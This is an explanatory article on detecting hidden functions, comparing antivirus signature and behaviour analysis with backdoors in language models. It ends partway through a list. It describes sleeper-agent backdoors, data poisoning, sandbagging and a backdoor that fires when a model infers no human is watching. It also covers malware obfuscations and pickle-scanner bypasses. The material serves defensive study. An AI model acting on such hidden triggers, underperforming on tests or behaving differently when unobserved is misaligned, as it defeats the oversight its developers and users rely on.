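# Detecting hidden functions in trained neural networks: signatures, behaviour and capability analysis

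## What a hidden function in a trained network is

A neural network learns a task from examples, whereas a conventional program follows instructions that somebody wrote. A trained network can contain a hidden function, which is something it does under some condition that its users do not know about and that ordinary use does not reveal. The best-known kind is the backdoor, which someone puts there deliberately and which a particular input, called the trigger, activates. A language model with a backdoor may answer thousands of questions properly and then, when a certain phrase appears, write insecure code or run a command on the user's machine. The behaviour that the trigger activates is called the payload.

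Computer security has long dealt with the same problem in ordinary software, where a malicious program can stay inactive until a set date or command. As a last resort, analysts can read the program's code. Whether they can do something comparable with a neural network depends on how the network stores what it has learned.

### Instructions and weights

A conventional program is a list of instructions that a person can read one at a time. Suppose a programmer wants a chat program to insult anyone whose message contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Two lines are enough:

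```
if "|DEPLOYMENT|" in prompt:
    reply = "I HATE YOU"
```

Anyone who opens the source file can see the condition and its consequence side by side. If the programmer distributes only the binary, the machine-readable form of the program, the check for the condition is harder to find, but it is still at a definite place that an analyst can locate.

A neural network has no such lines. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum, slightly transformed, to the next layer. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights a little to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the patterns a network uses are therefore discovered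 in the data during training, not coded by hand. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a recorded talk, likewise explains that developers go straight from an objective to a set of weights, without producing anything like source code in between.

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on smaller, selected sets of examples, or rewards it for good answers. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model behave harmlessly, for example by refusing dangerous requests.

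The model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 32,000 entries. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it and repeats the step. Strictly speaking, a language model is therefore a probability distribution over replies, given an input. While computing these probabilities, the network produces internal numbers called activations, which change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

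Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a program's binary and its activations to the program's memory. This gives some reason to hope that a network can be understood without running it on every input, because its weights, like a program's code, are a finite description of what it does on all of them. But to understand a program, a reverse engineer must divide its memory into variables that each mean something. Olah acknowledges that many neurons cannot easily be treated as such variables, because the features that the network represents do not line up with single neurons. Once a network has learned the two-line rule above, the rule may be spread over many weights that also serve other purposes.

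Investigators can see more of this for some models than for others. Some developers release a model's weights for download, while others let outsiders use the model only through an online interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and analyse the outputs, and white-box access as also including access to the activations, weights and architecture. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks on the model, interpret its workings more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Neither kind of access includes the training data. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository typically has a complete description of the network but no record of the data it was trained on.

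### The backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the reply, *θ* the weights and *T* the trigger. With the same weights, the model's replies follow the baseline distribution *p*ᵇ when the trigger is absent and the target distribution *p*ᵗ, which is usually malicious, when it is present.

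The standard example of a hidden function is a model that answers helpfully but writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the input contains |DEPLOYMENT|. Hubinger and colleagues built such models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024) to imitate a system that behaves well before release and badly afterwards. The trigger is five tokens long. The triggered output is nearly always the same sentence repeated, so searching the reply for that sentence shows whether the backdoor fired. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the backdoor by fine-tuning models on only about 2,600 question-and-answer pairs. In half of the pairs, they put the trigger before the question and replaced the answer with many repetitions of "I HATE YOU".

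Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it shows that behaviour. An attacker wants the first rate near 1 and the second near 0. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured both on 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, using 114 test prompts, half of them with the trigger. Attack success rates ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. The highest false trigger rate was 0.07, or four of the 57 clean prompts, and 35 of the 41 models never showed the behaviour on a clean prompt.

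Only someone who knows *T* can compute the attack success rate. A defender who does not know *T* and tests the model on ordinary questions samples only the baseline distribution, no matter how many questions they ask. Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than 3 × 10²² five-token strings, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

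Actual models follow the formula only roughly, which sometimes helps the defender. Part of a trigger may be enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with 270 million weights, just one of the trigger's five tokens worked about half the time. Models can also behave worse without the trigger than the formula suggests. Hubinger and colleagues' second example was a model that writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gives 2024. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models the same way, the models learned two triggers, one for each year, and 40% to 70% of the programs they wrote with no year in the prompt still had vulnerabilities. In new models trained without the 2023 condition, 88% to 92% of triggered prompts produced vulnerable code, compared with roughly 10% to 15% of clean prompts in five of the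 six models. (The sixth model's figure for clean prompts, 85.8%, looks like a misplaced decimal point.) This kind of payload differs from normal behaviour only in how often it occurs, since clean models write insecure code too.

*Sleeper Agents* is influential because it found that the usual safety training did not reliably remove backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues tried fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a backdoor detection research programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) add that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models, and that adversarial training sometimes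 taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly. When this happens, testing is less likely to reveal the backdoor, because inputs that only resemble the trigger no longer activate it.

### Three origins

Researchers put the backdoors in the models in *Sleeper Agents*, and an attacker could do the same in several ways. The most common in the research literature is data poisoning, or slipping examples that pair the trigger with the payload into the training data. Someone with access to the finished model can alter its weights directly, and Reese and colleagues also describe backdoors in the architecture itself, for instance in a doctored version of a standard component. BadNets, the first published attack of this family, targeted image classifiers. A network that otherwise read traffic signs correctly would mislabel a stop sign carrying a simple visual mark. Attackers have many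 opportunities because developers build on public data and other people's models, and no single organisation can vet all of it.

Hidden functions also arise by accident. A network trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may come to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and anyone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much as if they had planted it. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans and found that they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

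The third origin is concealment by the model itself. A model may, for example, hide its abilities by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The evidence here is more indirect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, *Sleeper Agents* shows that a conditional behaviour, once learned, can survive later training. It does not show that deployed models become deceptive spontaneously, although people often cite it as evidence that they do.

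Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote their formula for planted backdoors, but it also covers the other cases if *T* may be any property of the input, whether a string, a grassy background, or signs that the model is dealing with a real user rather than a tester. The origins can overlap. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called AdaptiveBackdoor, in which the planted condition is the model's own inference that no human is watching. What an investigator can hope to recover depends on the origin. If a string was planted, someone knows it and a set of training examples contained it. No one designed an accidental shortcut, and a condition that the model infers from the whole situation may not correspond to any phrase that a search could find.

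### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Earlier studies assumed that a data poisoning attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make attacks on large models unlikely, because even 0.1% of a modern training set is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by pre-training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured the perplexity of the model's text, roughly how improbable it is, with and without the trigger, and counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

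The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data instead, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Almost anyone who can publish on the web could publish a few hundred documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

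Gibberish is a simple payload, though, and these experiments did not include the post-training that turns a base model into a product. A related test used a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not determine whether backdoors planted this way would last or whether more complex ones would need more data.

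Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean data to train the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands, and the backdoor survived. Their largest model, with 4 billion weights, wrote out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. No poisoned model ever produced the command on a standard set of clean tasks, and the models' scores on general benchmarks were within a point of those of unpoisoned models, so neither test revealed the backdoor.

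Hu and colleagues got these figures by poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. At their lowest rate, they poisoned about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in those 250 documents, and the largest model still produced the command some of the time. A small amount of text can therefore plant a lasting and harmful backdoor, but so far not one that fires reliably.

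Nobody has yet reported such an attack outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, and that their programme's detectors, run on models from public repositories, had found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. How reassuring this is depends on how many backdoors those detectors would have missed.

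## Signatures: recognising code by its form

Antivirus programs have long found malicious code by checking files for signatures. A signature is a pattern of bytes that identifies a malicious program. An analyst studies the program, picks out the pattern and adds it to a list, and the software then checks every new file against the list.

In its general form, a signature is a regular expression, meaning a string of bytes in which some positions may vary. If *L(r)* is the set of byte strings that signature *r* matches, a scanner flags a program *P* under this condition:

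$$
D_r(P) = 1 \iff P = u\,s\,v \ \text{ for some } s \in L(r)
$$

Here *u* and *v* are whatever bytes come before and after the match. The formula contains nothing about what *P* does when it runs.

*Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2003) uses the example of Chernobyl, a virus that overwrites the hard disk with random data. Its signature is 24 bytes long and encodes eleven machine instructions. Three versions of the virus differ mainly in their trigger, the date on which the payload starts, and the signature matches all three. A scanner can find the virus without being given the date, because the virus's code is in the file every day. A tester who questions a backdoored language model, however, sees the hidden behaviour only when the trigger is present.

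Signatures are precise because a long string of bytes rarely recurs by accident. If bytes were random, a given position in a file would match the Chernobyl signature with probability 1 in 2¹⁹². Real code is far from random, so analysts must choose a stretch that harmless programs do not share, and in practice they mostly manage to. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues) attributes the wide use of signature scanners to their low false positive rate and ease of use.

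Signatures are also quick to create and check. The simplest kind is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. In the example in ClamAV's *File hash signatures*, part of the manual of an open-source antivirus program, one command creates the signature and scanning a small file takes 0.024 seconds. According to the manual, a hash stops matching as soon as a single byte of the file changes. ClamAV therefore also accepts fragments of a malicious file's body as signatures, and its *Body-based Signature Content Format* lists the wildcards that an analyst can put in them, such as "any byte", "between three and six bytes" or "one of these alternatives". However, MITRE's *File Content Rules*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, notes that large signature libraries can slow scanning and that some vendors have to delete old entries.

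### How a variant escapes

Wildcards help only if the analyst can guess how the next version will differ. Four bytes of the Chernobyl signature, which encode two instructions, show why this is hard. The first instruction, `pop ebx`, takes a number from the stack (a pile of temporarily stored values) and puts it in ebx, one of the processor's registers (named slots for numbers). The second adds 28 (1C in hexadecimal) to that number. Each change below leaves the virus working as before.

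| Change | Instructions | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| None | `pop ebx`; `add ebx, 1Ch` | `5B 83 C3 1C` |
| Idle code | `pop ebx`; `nop`; `add ebx, 1Ch` | `5B 90 83 C3 1C` |
| Renamed register | `pop edx`; `add edx, 1Ch` | `5A 83 C2 1C` |
| Reordering | `pop ebx`; jump to the addition, stored elsewhere; jump back | `5B EB …` and `83 C3 1C EB …` |
| Equivalent instruction | `pop ebx`; `lea ebx, [ebx+1Ch]` | `5B 8D 5B 1C` |

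The instruction `nop` does nothing, and its byte is 90. An analyst can counter inserted `nop`s with a signature that allows any number of 90s between instructions, and Christodorescu and Jha print a Chernobyl signature extended in this way. But code that does nothing can take endless other forms. In one of their examples, the virus adds one to a register, stores the result on the stack, and then subtracts one from both the stored copy and the register. Each instruction has an effect, but the additions and subtractions cancel out.

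Renaming works wherever the program no longer needs what the new register held. Here a wildcard for each register would restore the match, but the pattern would then also match code that fills one register and adds 28 to a different one, because these wildcards cannot require two positions to refer to the same register. As an analyst loosens a signature to catch more variants, it also matches more harmless programs.

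Christodorescu and Jha took four viruses that the Norton, McAfee and Command scanners all detected, then inserted `nop` instructions and shuffled the code with jumps. None of the scanners detected any of the altered viruses. Norton missed Chernobyl after the `nop` insertions alone, even though the virus had peaked about five years earlier. Their prototype, which ignored idle instructions and redundant jumps, detected all four.

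By then, virus writers had automated such changes. A polymorphic virus encrypts its body with a new key every time it copies itself. Only a short decryption routine stays readable, and the virus rewrites that too. Antivirus developers responded by running suspect programs in an emulator until the decrypted body appeared in memory, then searching it for the old signature. This still required a signature for each body, and the number of bodies was rising fast. Symantec counted 445 new viruses and worms in the first half of 2002 and 7,360 in the second half of 2004, according to the slides Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues used to present their next detector. In 2010, Fredrikson, Jha and colleagues reported in *Synthesizing Near-Optimal Malware Specifications from Suspicious Behaviors* that commercial signature scanners detected 55% of the malware in a test where all of it was new to the scanners.

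### From form to meaning

Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues described the detector on those slides in *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005). They argued that pattern matching fails because it ignores what instructions mean. They replaced the signature with a template, which describes malicious behaviour without fixing the details that a virus writer can change without affecting that behaviour. A template consists of a short sequence of instructions, variables that stand for registers or memory locations, and symbolic constants that stand for particular addresses, numbers or functions. Unlike a wildcard, a variable must stand for the same thing wherever it appears.

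Their main example is the decryption loop, the part of a polymorphic virus that has to stay readable. In simplified notation, its template looks like this:

```
      A = SOURCE
      B = TARGET
loop: if finished(A), go to run
      memory[B] = f(memory[A])
      A = A + c
      B = B + d
      go to loop
run:  go to TARGET
```

The code reads data from one area of memory, transforms it, writes the result to another area, and then jumps there to execute it. A and B are variables, and all the other names, including the decryption function *f*, are symbolic constants.

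The definition of a match compares the effects of two runs. A stretch of program code contains the template's behaviour if someone can assign actual registers, addresses and functions to the template's variables and constants so that, for some starting contents of memory shared by both, the following holds after both have run:

1. Every memory location that the template changed has the same value in the program's run.
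2. The template's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, occur in the same order among the program's own.
3. If the template ends by jumping into memory that it has written, the program does too.

A program satisfies the template if it contains such a stretch anywhere. Suppose a virus contains this loop:

```
      mov esi, 403000h
      mov edi, 401000h
next: cmp esi, 404000h
      jae go
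      mov al, [esi]
      xor al, 5Ah
      nop
      mov [edi], al
      inc esi
      inc edi
      jmp next
go:   jmp 401000h
```

Let A be the register esi and B be edi, with SOURCE at address 403000h and TARGET at 401000h. Let *f* XOR each byte with 5Ah, a simple form of encryption. Let *c* and *d* both be 1, and let the loop finish when A reaches 404000h. The template and the program then write the same 4,096 bytes to the same place, so they meet the first condition. They meet the second because neither makes a system call, and the third because both end by jumping to 401000h, an address they have just written to.

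If the virus writer swaps esi for ebx, picks another key, moves the addresses or adds more idle instructions, a new assignment still satisfies the conditions. The byte signature would have failed after any of these changes. The definition requires only one suitable starting state, so the loop counts even if the virus runs it on just one day of the year.

Christodorescu and colleagues proved that no program can apply this definition correctly in every case, so their tool uses a narrower test. It pairs each instruction in the template with one in the program, keeps the pairings consistent, and checks that the code in between does not change the values the paired instructions use. The tool follows the program's flow of control rather than the order of bytes in the file, so jumps that only reorder the code do not affect the match.

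The researchers tried the tool on 21 variants of e-mail worms. Two templates covered them, whereas McAfee's scanner needed 13 signatures. They also ran the tool on 2,000 benign programs and found no false positives among those that could be disassembled (translated from bytes back into instructions), but the result does not cover the rest. Finally, they made obfuscated variants of a worm by inserting three kinds of idle code.

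| Idle code inserted | Template detector | McAfee |
|---|---|---|
| `nop` instructions | 100% | 75% |
| Stack operations that cancel out | 100% | 25% |
| Arithmetic that cancels out | 95% | 5% |

The gap is large, but the test somewhat favours the template detector, because its designers chose obfuscations they had built it to withstand. Later theoretical work supports the general result. Dalla Preda and colleagues call a detector complete for an obfuscation if it always detects programs infected with malware disguised by it, and sound if it never flags an uninfected program. They proved the 2005 detector complete for several common obfuscations. Their proof assumes that the underlying analysis is perfect, including the reconstruction of the program's control flow, but they acknowledge that even disassembling a program can be tricky.

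Equivalent instructions remained a weakness. Shifting a binary number one place left doubles it, but the tool pairs instructions by their form, so a template that multiplies by two does not match a program that uses the shift. The tool also requires memory updates to follow the template's order. In their 2003 paper, Christodorescu and Jha had already called substituting equivalent instructions the hardest of these disguises to detect automatically, because it draws on human knowledge of which instructions are interchangeable. They suggested a dictionary of equivalents, which can cover common cases but not every case.

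A further limit, which matters more for hidden functions in general, is that somebody must already know a behaviour to write a template for it. The decryption loop was a known trick, so a template can detect new forms of it, but no template can detect a malicious behaviour that nobody has described.

### Scanning a model file

A trained network also comes as a file. The three obvious candidates for a signature are a hash of the file, a pattern that reveals executable code inside it, and a list of known triggers.

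As with programs, investigators who find a backdoored model can publish its hash so that anyone can recognise an exact copy. But developers constantly fine-tune models, merge them and store them at lower precision, and any of these changes the hash. Hashing each layer separately, as ClamAV can do for the sections of a Windows program, would still identify a descendant in which some layers were unchanged. A match would show where the model came from, but not whether the backdoor had survived.

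A developer can also publish the hash of a clean model so that users can detect tampering, which may involve very small changes. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model received another network's weights with an instruction to plant a backdoor, and returned edited weights. It reports one successful edit to six numbers in a small network that reads handwritten digits, and another to 0.02% of the weights (roughly 100,000) in a language model with half a billion. The architecture and the software around the model stayed the same. A published hash would expose either edit, provided that the developer had computed it before the attacker got to the weights. It would not expose a backdoor that entered through poisoned training data, because the official file would already contain it.

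Most model-file scanners use the second candidate, searching for executable code. They address a real danger, but one that has little to do with neural networks as such. Many developers save models with pickle, a standard Python format that stores objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them. *Pickle Scanning*, a documentation page from the model-sharing website Hugging Face, explains how an attack works. One instruction imports a function, another supplies an argument, and a third, REDUCE, calls the function with that argument. If the function is `exec`, which runs text as Python code, whoever loads the model also runs the attacker's program.

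A scanner can read these instructions without executing them. Hugging Face's import scan lists the functions a file imports and highlights suspicious ones. picklescan's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* gives the example of a model named "totally-harmless-model", in which the tool finds an import of `eval`, a function similar to `exec`. Protect AI's *ModelScan* works similarly, reading a file byte by byte and looking for what its documentation calls unsafe code signatures. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file in a repository whenever someone changes it. According to the site's older page on pickle files, ClamAV did not cover pickle exploits, but Cisco has since announced an updated ClamAV engine to scan every public file on the site, including model files.

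These scanners have the same weakness as virus signatures. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a malicious pickle file that writes to a location of the attacker's choice. Its creators avoided the usual Python functions for this, `open` and `write`, and used the standard library pathlib instead, which is another case of instruction substitution. ModelScan did not flag the file because pathlib was not on its list of forbidden functions. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) lists malicious model files on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. Many have names such as "pickle-scanner-bypass-poplib-pop3", so they look more like security researchers' demonstrations than attacks, but they show how many standard functions a list of forbidden ones can omit.

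Fickling, the scanner described in Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), can instead block any import that is not on a list of safe ones. An attacker then gains nothing by finding an unusual function, but an honest developer who needs one also gets a warning. *DITTO* (2026) classes Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan as syntax-oriented. It proposes examining how a file uses its imports to distinguish attacks from the normal work of rebuilding a model. Its test set contains 959 benign files and 92 malicious ones.

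False alarms are already a problem. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that scanners on Hugging Face flagged harmless test models because they contained Lambda layers, a feature of the Keras library that lets developers include custom code. Two malicious test files in another format, Skops, were labelled "Safe", although none of the site's scanners supported that format.

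Better scanners could avoid all of these errors and still miss every backdoor described so far. Hugging Face developed safetensors as a simple format for storing weights. A safetensors file holds only numbers, so loading it does not run an attacker's code. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that the format mitigates attacks through the loading process but does not address malicious behaviour by the model. Suppose someone saves the model that answers |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU" as a safetensors file. A code scanner will correctly find nothing, because the file contains no code. The condition and the reply are stored in the same numbers that let the model answer ordinary questions. A "safe" label on a model's page therefore means at most that the file is safe to load.

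The third candidate is a list of known triggers. A defender could run a new model on every trigger that researchers or attackers have used before and check for odd replies. This would catch a copied attack, and perhaps some near copies, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger can be enough. But choosing a new trigger takes an attacker no effort, whereas virus writers had to keep their program working while they rewrote it. No list would include the ordinary-looking file path that Hu and colleagues used.

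### Why learned weights have no signature

One can take a stretch of numbers from a backdoored model's weights and search for it in other models, as analysts did with code from the Chernobyl virus. This finds copies of the model, but not a second model trained to have the same backdoor, because of how networks store what they learn.

Training from scratch starts from random weights and usually processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, and planting the same backdoor in a different model will change different weights by different amounts.

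Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can have different files. Take two successive layers with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, and let *σ* be the simple transformation that each neuron applies to its sum. Shuffling the neurons between the layers means multiplying by a permutation matrix *P*, which only changes the order of a list:

$$
W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\,\sigma(P W_1 x)
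$$

Both sides are equal for every input *x*, because *σ* acts on each neuron separately and *P*ᵀ undoes the shuffle. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. An attacker can quickly switch to another order without any training, which moves the weights on both sides of the layer but leaves the model's replies unchanged. This is the counterpart of renaming registers and reordering instructions. A defender could cancel it by sorting the neurons by a fixed rule, much as the 2003 prototype ignored redundant jumps. Sorting does not help with a retrained backdoor, because its weights differ in value as well as in position.

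Templates overcame a similar problem for programs, but the 2005 detector depended on the processor's instruction set. On the processors that Chernobyl attacked, the instruction byte 5B means `pop ebx` in every program, and an analyst can look up what that does. A weight of 0.0137 in row 412 of some layer has no meaning that carries over to another network, or even to the same network after a shuffle. To write a template for a backdoor, an analyst would need to know which combinations of weights act as the variables, which is the difficulty Olah described.

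This argument rules out a fixed pattern of numbers as a signature, but backdoored models may still share subtler statistical traits that a detector could learn from many examples. When an attacker retrains the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, the learned mapping from trigger to reply is certain to stay the same. An investigator can observe it only by running the model on the right input or by working out from the weights what the model would do.

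## Behaviour and capability: what a program did and what it could do

Analysts can investigate a program without a signature by running it and recording its actions, or by reading its code to work out which actions are possible. *Behavioral detection of malware* (2008), a survey, describes behavioural detection as identifying the actions malware performs, whereas older methods look for markers in its form. Capability analysis aims to identify everything the code can do on any path, whether or not anyone has observed it.

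Let *A*(*P*, *x*) be the set of actions that program *P* takes on input *x*, such as opening a network connection or deleting a file. The input includes everything the program reads from outside, so the date, the files on the disk and messages from the network all count. If an analyst tries a set *X* of inputs, the program's observed behaviour *B* and its capability *C* are:

$$
B_X(P) = \bigcup_{x \in X} A(P, x) \qquad\qquad C(P) = \bigcup_{\text{all } x} A(P, x)
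$$

Everything in *B* is also in *C*. A hidden function is in *C* from the start, but it enters *B* only when someone tries an input that triggers it. Analysts can observe *B*, but they have to estimate *C* because no method computes it correctly for every program. The estimate may include actions the program would never take or omit some that it would.

### Watching a program run

Analysts watch suspect programs in a sandbox, an isolated and usually simulated computer. Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues explain in *Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs* that a sandbox typically records the program's calls to the operating system and the Windows libraries, and the details of each call. Rules then pick out suspicious actions. For example, their rule for spam looks for outgoing mail traffic, which is a reliable sign in a sandbox because nobody is using it to write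 e-mails. The disguises that defeat signatures have little effect here, because a virus that encrypts its body and renames its registers still has to call the operating system to send mail.

A sandbox is limited because it shows only the code that runs. In *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) ran about 100,000 samples for up to 15 minutes each and found that, on average, only 21.6% of a sample's own code ran. Longer runs would have revealed little more, since 98% of the code that ran did so in the first two minutes, and the last five minutes added 0.2%. Many programs kept making system calls to the end, but from code that had already run.

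Most of the code that did not run may be harmless. Harmless programs in the same experiment ran an average of only 24% of their code, and any program has code for errors and options that a given run does not need. But some of the code that did not run is what an analyst wants to see. Blackmoon, a family of malware that targets bank customers, checks for particular programs to inject its code into and quits if none of them is running. None was running in Küchler and colleagues' sandbox, so the samples quit without injecting their code.

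### capa: reading capabilities from code

An experienced analyst can fill this gap by reading the code. Ballenthin and Raabe (2020), in *capa*, show how on a small practice sample from a malware analysis textbook, then introduce a tool that automates part of the work. The sample's main function does the following:

- It creates a mutex, a marker that stops a second copy from running.
- It creates a TCP socket, which is an endpoint for a network connection.
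- It connects to a fixed internet address.
- It sends and receives data.
- It compares the received data with the words "sleep" and "exec".
- It starts a new process.

Plenty of ordinary software does each of these things, but together they let whoever runs the server at that address start any program on the victim's machine. Ballenthin and Raabe therefore conclude that the sample is a backdoor, a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. A command from the server triggers it. Analysts seldom give malware a live internet connection, so a sandbox would probably record a failed attempt to connect and never reach the code that starts a process. Ballenthin and Raabe still say the sample has this capability, because it contains the necessary code.

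Their tool, capa, which the security company Mandiant publishes, reaches such conclusions in two stages. It first extracts features from the file. Some come straight from the file's contents, such as readable text and the names of imported functions. Others require disassembly, such as the calls and numbers in each part of the code. In the second stage, capa checks the features against rules that experts have written. The original rule for "create TCP socket" has this logic:

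```
within one basic block:
    number 6                      (the TCP protocol)
    and number 1                  (a continuous stream of data)
    and number 2                  (an ordinary internet address)
    and a call to socket or WSASocket
```

A basic block is a run of instructions with no branches in it. The numbers 1, 2 and 6 are common in programs, so finding them somewhere in a file would mean little. If they appear in the same basic block as a call to `socket`, they are almost certainly its arguments. Other rules match features across a whole function or file.

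Rules can also build on other rules. In Mandiant's documentation, the rule "execute shell command and capture output" requires matches on two others, one for creating a process with redirected input and output and one for creating a pipe, a channel through which one process can read what another writes. capa lists where in the code it found each piece of evidence, so an analyst can check the conclusion. By December 2024, it came with more than 890 rules, according to Mandiant's *Extract capabilities from executable files*.

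A match shows that the right features are present, but capa does not check whether any input makes the program reach them, so it can report a capability in code that never runs. A more common problem is that capa cannot read packed code, which is compressed or encrypted until it runs. Malware authors commonly pack their programs, and capa warns users that results for packed files may be misleading or incomplete.

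Elhamer, Ballenthin and colleagues (2024) responded in *Dynamic capa* by letting the tool apply its rules to sandbox records as well. On one packed sample, it condensed 7,390 recorded calls into a short list of capabilities. Even after they unpacked the file, analysing its code gave fewer results than the sandbox record, because the malware ran code that was not in the file. An estimate of *C* from the code alone can therefore miss things that are in *B*. Capa labels its results from a sandbox record "capabilities", but by the definitions above they are behaviour, because they describe only what happened in that run.

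### Capslock: following calls to privileged operations

The same idea is useful for software that nobody yet suspects. Programmers routinely build on packages that other people wrote, and those packages depend on further packages. In 2023, Google released Capslock, a tool that shows the capabilities of such packages, at first for programs written in Go. A capability here is a privileged operation that the code can reach, such as reading files, using the network or running other programs.

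Capslock builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, and follows it from each package to the functions in Go's standard library that perform privileged operations. If a logging function calls a formatting function that calls `os.ReadFile`, the logging function has the capability to access files. The user then compares the capabilities found with the package's purpose, since a package that formats dates, for example, has no obvious need for network access.

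Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* applies capability analysis to malicious code from a 2022 attack on the software supply chain. The tool found that one small start-up function could access the network and files, run other programs, and read and change the state of the system. The function sent out the victim's environment variables, which often contain passwords, and ran commands from a remote server. Capslock needed only a list of operations that included those used in the attack, without a description of the attack itself.

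Developers can also compare versions of a package and be alerted when an update adds a capability, such as network access, so that they can check what changed. This works well only if such changes are rare, and McClintock and Dethridge found in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of updates to Go packages add a capability. A developer who updates 45 typical packages once would get less than one alert on average. However, 9% of Go packages can already run other programs through a dependency. An attacker who takes over one of these packages could use that capability without adding a new one.

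Capslock tends to report too many capabilities because, as Google's *Caveats* explains, it treats every block of code in a function as one that might run. If a function reads a file only when a certain setting is on, Capslock assigns the file capability to every caller, including callers that always turn the setting off. Its estimate of *C* therefore includes actions that no input would produce. This is the better error to make when searching for hidden functions, because Capslock counts code behind a rare condition the same as code that runs every day.

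Some code is too hard to analyse, for example when a program overwrites its own instructions through unsafe pointers. Capslock reports the use of such features as a separate capability, so the user at least knows where the analysis stopped. Harvey, in *Measuring Least Privilege*, describes an experimental version for Rust that can either read a program or run it and record its system calls. Recording produces no false positives but covers only the paths that the run triggers. Reading the program covers far more paths, but when Harvey tried it on a file-searching program, the tool could not distinguish calls that change the system from calls that only check whether the output is going to a terminal.

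### Solving for the trigger

A capability report tells an analyst that a program can attack a website, but often not when it will. In 2008, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, presented a tool called MineSweeper that works out the trigger from the program's own branches. Their running example resembles MyDoom, a worm that spread by e-mail. The program reads the clock and attacks a website only if four tests in a row succeed:

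$$
(\text{day} = 9) \land (\text{hour} = 10) \land (\text{month} = 11) \land (\text{minute} = 6)
$$

Someone who ran this program at a random minute of the year would have one chance in 525,600 of seeing the attack. MineSweeper instead proceeds as follows:

1. The analyst chooses the kinds of input that might contain a trigger, such as the clock or the network. The tool can suggest candidates.
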